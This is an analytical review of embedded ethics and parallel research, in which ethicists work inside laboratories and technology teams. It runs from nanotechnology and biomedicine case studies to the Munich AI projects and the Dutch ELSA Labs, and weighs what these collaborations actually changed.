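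In the 2013 chapter, Guchet turns such comparisons into a method for doing ethics with scientists. The philosophers and scientists read the same texts to give the scientists better concepts for describing what they were making. They also compared the group's design with other possible ones. The reviewer thought that some comparisons were not really relevant, that others might be illuminating, and that the method depends on which alternatives happen to exist at the time.

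Guchet's final report makes a much larger claim, that choosing a design strategy always involves a position on values, usually an unspoken one. The motor is not a clear example. The group decided against assembling it from a plan because it had no plan, and that reason doesn't involve a position on values.

The Toulouse group later changed its approach and gave technical reasons for doing so. In *FLANAMOVE* (2012), Vieu, Thibault and colleagues reported that a membrane lying directly on a surface left some of the motor's proteins too little room to insert themselves and fold correctly. They tried other membranes and produced two of the six essential proteins together inside artificial vesicles, but had not yet assembled the motor.

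Vieu's own thinking may have changed more. In a 2017 interview with Bensaude-Vincent, published as *Interview de Christophe Vieu, directeur de recherche au LAAS, Toulouse* (2019), he said that he would not have turned to ethics without nanotechnology and mentioned his meetings with teams of philosophers. By then his institute had a group for ethical reflection, and seven of the institute's roughly 700 people were fully committed to it. But Vieu did not mention Guchet or the motor, and he had some reason to be polite about philosophers because Bensaude-Vincent had been a partner in Guchet's project.

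### Ecotoxicology in Norway

Wickson took a much larger part in the daily work of her laboratory. The researchers there studied how genetically modified organisms, and the pesticides used with them, affect the environment. They were not developing a technology, but research of this kind informs companies, regulators and the public, so it can influence many technologies at once. It also involves value judgments, since someone has to decide which organisms to test and which changes in them count as harm.

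Wickson learned the group's methods and protocols, took part in its work and made friends with some of the researchers. This follows the historian Peter Galison's idea of a "trading zone", a setting in which people from different disciplines develop enough common language to work together. She reported that she and the researchers came to understand each other better and began to question their own ways of doing research. Her mere presence seemed to make people think about ethics.

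Because friendships take time, she could get to know only a few of the researchers. She also accepted that the approach was unlikely to change what kind of research the laboratory did. She saw its value in understanding how scientists actually study risks and in getting them to reflect on how others use their results to assess technologies.

The reviewer thought that such personal ties could have a very long-lasting influence. That is possible, but if people think about ethics because the ethicist is there, the effect may end when she leaves. Only a later visit could settle this. Friendship also makes it harder for the ethicist to be the watchdog that Grunwald wanted. Schuurbiers had already found it difficult to criticise his hosts when he was only a guest.

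### Immunosignaturing

Lucivero studied immunosignaturing, a technology with very large promises attached to it, which uses a microchip to read the pattern of antibodies in a person's blood. Harth reported in *Infection Control Today* that its developers had tried it on about 20 diseases and found a distinctive pattern for each, and that they could distinguish blood taken 21 days after a vaccination from blood taken on the day of the vaccination. The method compares each person with their own baseline. "A world without patients" was the motto of the Arizona State University spin-off that made the chips, according to Lucivero's *Expecting Diagnostics, Diagnosing Expectations. The Plausibility Framework in Use*.

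In the 2013 volume she calls her method "situating and thickening". She traced how immunosignaturing had developed, and she distinguished projects and visions that the researchers talked about as if they were one. Checking whether a vaccine has worked, for instance, is a modest use that raises few new moral questions. Monitoring healthy people for years to catch diseases early raises many more, such as who may see the results and what people should do about a warning when they feel well. The same chip might serve both purposes, so an ethicist who discusses "immunosignaturing" in general can easily attribute the problems of one use to the other.

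This is a good answer to the complaint that ethicists make far-fetched promises more credible. Lucivero thinks the laboratory is a good place to examine a promise because the technology's history and the work of making it are still visible there, whereas the public usually gets a simplified version. An ethicist can explain the scientists' metaphors and the technical conditions a promise depends on, which can help the scientists choose what to pursue. In her later work on plausibility, Lucivero examines expectations about the technical project and about the setting in which people would use the technology. Van der Burg had made a similar division when she studied the plans for the mammograph and then the practice of screening.

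The ethicists seem to have benefited most, since they could now discuss one promise at a time. The reviewer describes what such feedback is supposed to do for scientists but mentions no decision it changed. A company may also not want to separate its promises, because a vague and attractive motto can help it raise money.

### The lithium chip

Krabbenborg doubted that the laboratory floor was the best place to start. She wrote that little happens there much of the time, that an ethicist's questions lead only to minor modifications, and that people elsewhere make the decisions about policy and funding. Her doctoral research was part of NanoNed's technology assessment programme, according to the University of Groningen (2013), and Arie Rip was one of her supervisors. The subtitle of her thesis, *Involvement of civil society actors in nanotechnology* (2013), includes the phrase "creating productive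 spaces for interaction", and she organised workshops for the lithium chip.

Lithium is a common treatment for bipolar disorder. Patients need regular blood tests because the effective dose is close to a toxic one. A chip that let patients test themselves would give them more control, but it might also make them, rather than their doctors, responsible for noticing a dangerous result.

To explore such changes, Krabbenborg added an idea from the American philosopher John Dewey to constructive technology assessment workshops. Dewey thought that people deliberate through "dramatic rehearsal", in which they act out each possible course of action in their imagination to see where it leads before they commit to one. Krabbenborg's participants did this with scenarios in which the chip changed people's values, roles and responsibilities as well as their treatment. Such scenarios deal with techno-moral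 change, in which a technology changes the moral standards people use to judge it.

The reviewer objected that this loses the point of Dewey's idea. Dewey's dramatic rehearsal takes place in real life, when people are distressed and uncertain and their own values are at stake, and the reviewer thought it a mistake to expect the same benefits from a virtual version. How serious this objection is depends on who attends. A patient who takes lithium and a company that hopes to sell the chip both have a good deal at stake in a discussion of who should monitor the results, while a policy adviser may have much less.

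The reviewer also thought that Krabbenborg did not need Dewey, since one can defend scenarios simply as tools that help people discover things. The reviewer still accepted that the workshops seemed to make participants reflect and had real effects on research and development, but did not say what those effects were.

### Devices, plans and ways of thinking

None of the five cases offers good evidence that an ethicist changed a device. Van der Burg recommended the clearest change to a research plan, but the researchers do not seem to have adopted it. The reviewer reports an effect on research and development only for Krabbenborg's case. In Wickson's laboratory, and perhaps in Toulouse, the researchers' thinking changed. Lucivero mostly improved what ethicists could say about a technology.

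The Delft ethicists had more results to report from their work on the wastewater reactor and the sensors for elderly people. Like Krabbenborg, they had brought people from different organisations together in a workshop, while van der Burg, Guchet and Wickson dealt mainly with the researchers and their close collaborators. Engineers may be more willing to change a plan when a future user objects than when a philosopher does. If so, arranging the meeting could be the most useful thing an ethicist does. But the reactor and the sensors were also closer to use than a bacterial motor, which has no users to invite, and there are too few cases to tell which difference mattered more.

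## How the approach was restated for biomedicine and AI after 2013

Karin Jongsma and Annelien Bredenoord, two ethicists at University Medical Center Utrecht, wrote a version of parallel research for biomedicine that gives patients a larger part. In *Ethics parallel research* (2020), they observe that engineering ethicists already had ways of guiding a technology during its development. Nobody had spelled one out for bioethics, although biomedical researchers kept asking for guidance. They want the ethicist both to guide the development and to supply material for a moral evaluation of the technology. The evaluation is a further step that still needs moral theory, and they suggest wide reflective equilibrium, which the Delft ethicists had used with engineers.

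### The six ingredients

The approach has six overlapping "ingredients", which bioethicists were already using separately: disentangling wicked problems, early analysis, ethics from within, empirical research, participatory design, and attention to hard and soft impacts.

A problem is wicked if it involves many disciplines and parties who disagree about both what the problem is and how to solve it. Jongsma and Bredenoord's example is germline gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants would inherit. Some people think nobody should ever do this. Others see it as another way for carriers of a hereditary disease to have healthy children, and some think research on it is a moral duty. The ethicist first separates the arguments to find out where the parties actually disagree, which might be about the moral status of embryos, the value of having genetically related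 children, or how to interpret uncertain evidence on safety. She then weighs the arguments.

Organoid biobanks illustrate the next three ingredients. Organoids are small pieces of tissue, grown from human cells, that resemble an organ such as the gut. A biobank can store them indefinitely for research and treating patients. Ordinary research ethics fits this badly because informed consent and committee review work best for a definite study, and much of the research that will use the organoids has not been planned yet. Organoids also have commercial value, and some resemble brain tissue or early embryos, so donors, scientists and companies may want different things.

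Early analysis means the ethicist starts work before the biobank's rules are settled. One proposal, which Bredenoord had developed with a colleague, is "consent for governance". Donors learn at the start how the biobank will be run, and the biobank then has continuing duties to protect their privacy, keep them involved, share benefits and accept oversight. Ethics from within means the ethicist works alongside the scientists, so she knows which uses are realistic when she helps write the terms for owning organoids or contacting donors again.

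The empirical research included interviews with organoid donors who have cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease of the lungs and digestive system. Many felt both close to their organoids and distant from them, depending on the material, its intended use and their reasons for donating. Jongsma and Bredenoord use such findings to work out the conditions under which patients will donate and what a consent form should cover. This helps biobanks because donors who still feel connected to their tissue may care about uses that arise years after they sign. The findings do not settle what biobanks owe to donors who feel no connection.

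In participatory design, patients or members of the public help decide what the research is about, whom it recruits and how to apply the results. Jongsma and Bredenoord recommend this for medical AI, which may change the relationship between doctors and patients, and they think the public should have a say in what such systems are for. A full assessment of medical AI has to cover soft impacts, such as how doctors and machines share clinical judgment, as well as safety and cost. Jongsma and Bredenoord cite articles by Swierstra and van der Burg on soft impacts, but not the 2013 book.

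The paper gives patients more influence than that book did, and it gives the ethicist something more manageable to work on. Van der Burg could only advise physicists about which scanner to build, whereas the rules of a biobank are largely ethical and legal, so an ethicist can write some of them herself. But Jongsma and Bredenoord do not report a project in which the six ingredients together changed a technology. They mention HIT-CF, a European project that aims to set up an organoid biobank for rare cystic fibrosis mutations with ethics included in its design, but they give no results. They compare their approach to cooking, in which the whole is more than its ingredients, and add that a good meal does not need all six. This makes the approach adaptable but hard to test, because after any failure one can say that the project needed a different mix.

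### Staying independent

Jongsma and Bredenoord acknowledge that an embedded ethicist may "go native" and adopt the group's outlook, and that outsiders may see her as a window dresser whose presence makes a technology look responsible. They recommend that ethicists disclose the collaboration and any financial support, and that a project consult an external ethicist when it proposes specific guidelines.

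Disclosure lets readers discount what the ethicist says, but it does not help her speak more freely. It also misses loyalty that comes from friendship, as in Wickson's laboratory, where there may be no money to disclose. An external ethicist is better protection, but she arrives when there are guidelines to review, after the embedded ethicist has chosen which questions to raise. Someone also has to select and pay the external ethicist. Jongsma and Bredenoord's only advice against window dressing is to stay alert.

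Jongsma and Bredenoord concede two further problems. First, techno-moral change may begin while researchers are still developing the technology, so they want guidelines to remain flexible. This is sensible, but it makes going native harder to detect. An ethicist who comes to accept something she once opposed may be following a real change in morality, or may only have been influenced by spending three years with people who wanted it. Second, an ethicist may join too early or too late, because some technologies develop faster than expected and others fail. Jongsma and Bredenoord say that ethicists will have to learn to recognise the right moment, but do not explain how. They add that ethicists should ask patients about their expectations as well as their experiences.

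Later projects met the same difficulties. Ethicists in 4D PICTURE, which develops decision support tools for cancer care, decided that an embedded role was the right one, but they warn in *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care* that an ethicist so close to the research may leave more fundamental questions undiscussed, such as the growing influence of large technology companies on health care. Nordmann had made much the same objection in 2013. A narrower problem is getting developers to talk about ethical trouble in their own team, and confidentiality can help with this. *Integrating ethics in digital mental healthcare technologies* describes how ethicists interviewed colleagues who were developing a tool called Lina. Only the ethics team could read the transcripts, which made it easier for the developers to discuss such trouble.

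### Embedded ethics in Munich

Also in 2020, Stuart McLennan and colleagues proposed "embedded ethics" for AI in an article that Jongsma and Bredenoord cite. McLennan, Fiske and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich gave a fuller version in *Embedded ethics* (2022). By then, one review had counted 84 documents setting out ethical principles for AI, and many developers had no training in applying them.

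McLennan and colleagues propose that an ethicist should ideally be a dedicated member of the development team from the planning stage. A team that cannot afford this should at least have an ethicist regularly attend its meetings, since developers who call one only when they notice a problem will overlook others. The ethicist has to state which moral theory she is using and why it suits the project. The team should also agree in advance on who makes decisions and how to handle disagreements between the ethicist and developers, which Jongsma and Bredenoord leave open. One option, modeled on clinical ethics, is for the ethicist to advise and the lead developer to remain responsible.

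McLennan and colleagues discuss power more frankly than the Utrecht paper does. They mention the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru's departure from Google, and they accept that regulation or certification may sometimes be necessary to prevent ethics washing. Their argument about money is less convincing. They expect companies to accept embedded ethicists once the benefit to profits is clear, but an ethicist hired for that reason is in a weak position whenever the ethical option costs more.

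Breuer, Witz and colleagues (2024), in *Putting embedded ethics and social science into practice*, name the 2013 volume *Ethics on the Laboratory Floor* among the philosophical roots of embedded ethics. *Embedded ethics and the soft impacts of technology* presents attention to soft impacts as one of the approach's key benefits.

Breuer and colleagues describe the pilot project, Responsible Robotics, which ran from 2020 to 2024. Ethicists, social scientists and legal scholars joined a Munich group that was building GARMI, a humanoid robot for the care of older people. They had their own grant from a Bavarian research institute, so they did not depend on the roboticists for money. Separate funding protects independence better than disclosure does. The grant also paid for two of the roboticists, who acted as go-betweens. The ethicists arrived two years after the host project began and missed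 its formative stage, but the first prototype was still under construction.

The Munich social scientists noticed that when the roboticists met nurses to ask for feedback, they spent much of the time reassuring them, showing videos and stressing that there was nothing to fear from the robot. The partners in the Dutch sensor project had also begun with "acceptance" as their goal. The social scientists objected that trying to reassure people leaves little chance to learn from them. They then brought three roboticists and three nursing experts together to build Lego models and discuss what values should govern a care robot.

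Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues (2024), in *Embedded Ethics in Practice*, report that a Lego workshop in this project produced a shared framework of values, such as compassion and autonomy, that helped redirect the work. Breuer and colleagues are more cautious, calling such engagements modest in scale and saying that they "planted seeds". In later focus groups, members of the public kept turning from the realistic scenarios to superintelligence and robots replacing nurses, which gave GARMI's designers little help. The groups with health care workers were more useful.

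### What the ethicists changed

Willem and colleagues cover seven Munich projects since 2019 and nine methods, from literature reviews to workshops. In a project on AI for dermatology and radiology, the workshop discussions informed the limitations section of a joint paper on classifying skin lesions, and the team added a model card, a short description of what a model is for and where it may fail. In a project on brain implants, the ethicists observed researchers and patients and found a gap in the planning for what happens to an implant after a trial. They concluded that trials need exit plans and identified who should help write them.

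Another team tested models that flag abnormal chest X-rays. The performance gap between men and women was larger among old patients than among young ones, which left old women at a particular disadvantage. Checking sex and age separately could have missed this.

These results are better than those of most of the 2013 cases, but they are mainly changes to documents, plans and knowledge. For example, finding the bias in the X-ray models does not remove it. Willem and colleagues are also reporting on their own work and do not compare it with similar projects that had no ethicist. A careful computer scientist might have run the same bias analysis. They recommend at least one full-time position for the whole of a project and acknowledge that many projects cannot pay for it. Breuer and colleagues note "a certain silence" in the wider literature about the effects of such collaborations.

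More recent work shows interest in placing ethicists within research teams. Medical AI developers in focus groups for *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers* (2026) themselves suggested adding bioethicists to their teams. *Imagining an ethics for synthetic biology* (2026) draws on experience in a large research consortium to argue that occasional check-ins are not enough, and acknowledges that embedding ethics from the start was not easy.

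Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2026) draw on many more cases in *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*, which takes lessons from 70 "moral imagination" workshops with technology teams. But a workshop is a much smaller intervention than an ethicist who stays with a team, so the workshops cannot show what embedding adds. All seven authors worked for Google or Google DeepMind during the research, and three own stock in its parent company. They disclose this, as Jongsma and Bredenoord would want, but readers cannot tell what difference it made.

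### The Dutch ELSA Labs

Ethical work on AI in the Netherlands took a different institutional form, the "ELSA Lab", in which universities, companies, public bodies and citizens study AI together. ELSA stands for ethical, legal and societal aspects, and is the European counterpart of ELSI. The Netherlands AI Coalition, a public-private partnership founded in 2019, promoted these labs. According to the coalition's *Magazine ELSA Labs* (2023), developers usually involve citizens only at the end, when there is little room for major changes. Six labs received public funding in 2021, on subjects including public safety, defence, and poverty and debt. By 2023 the coalition counted 23 labs, and *What's economics got to do with it* (2025) refers to investment in 30.

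Van der Burg directly links this work to the earlier practice. Her CV, ICT-AGRI-FOOD's *Simone van der Burg*, records that she moved to Wageningen in 2018 and led the coalition's working group on ethical and societal aspects of AI in agriculture and food in 2020. NL AIC lists her as the contact for the Wageningen lab on sustainable food systems. Some of that lab's private partners are "co-funders", who develop an AI application that the lab then assesses, monitors and improves, so companies help pay for the lab that assesses their products. A coalition representative told Computer Weekly that each lab is "completely independent", but she meant that the coalition does not own the labs, which does not address the companies' role.

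Vincent Blok, the Wageningen lab's scientific lead, acknowledges the tension in the coalition's magazine, saying that older ELSA research dealt mainly with publicly funded science, while in AI the ethical requirements compete with economic ones. A newer lab, for technical industry, makes the economic aim explicit. The Dutch Research Council announced its funding in March 2025, according to the University of Groningen's *NWO will fund ELSA Lab for Technical Industry led by UG researchers* (2025). Another of the university's articles, *Our challenge is to de-risk the use of AI in Dutch industry*, raises the worry that strict European rules on cameras could slow the adoption of AI, and the question of how to keep robots' cameras from violating workers' privacy. Both are reasonable concerns, but a lab whose task is to de-risk the use of AI is unlikely to conclude that a factory should do without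 the robots.

To earn the coalition's label, a lab fills in a form that includes a question about how it will measure its impact. Published answers are harder to find. Van Houdt notes in *ELSA 2.0* that critics had called earlier ELSA programmes ineffective. *Navigating many voices* (2025), which reflects on the difficulties of trying out a new method in the poverty and debt lab, says that frameworks of this kind have had limited uptake. *ELSA Labs for responsible AI* (2025), from Wageningen, argues that some existing approaches change designs but overlook power, while others encourage dialogue that does not affect the design. It offers the labs a work process for doing both. Blok had said in 2023 that researchers still needed to learn what motivates engineers to take part and which interventions bring ethical concerns into a redesign. How to put the approach into practice was still the topic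 of a 4TU.Federation call for papers with a September 2026 deadline, *How can Ethical, Legal, and Social Aspects (ELSA) approaches operationalise Responsible AI*.
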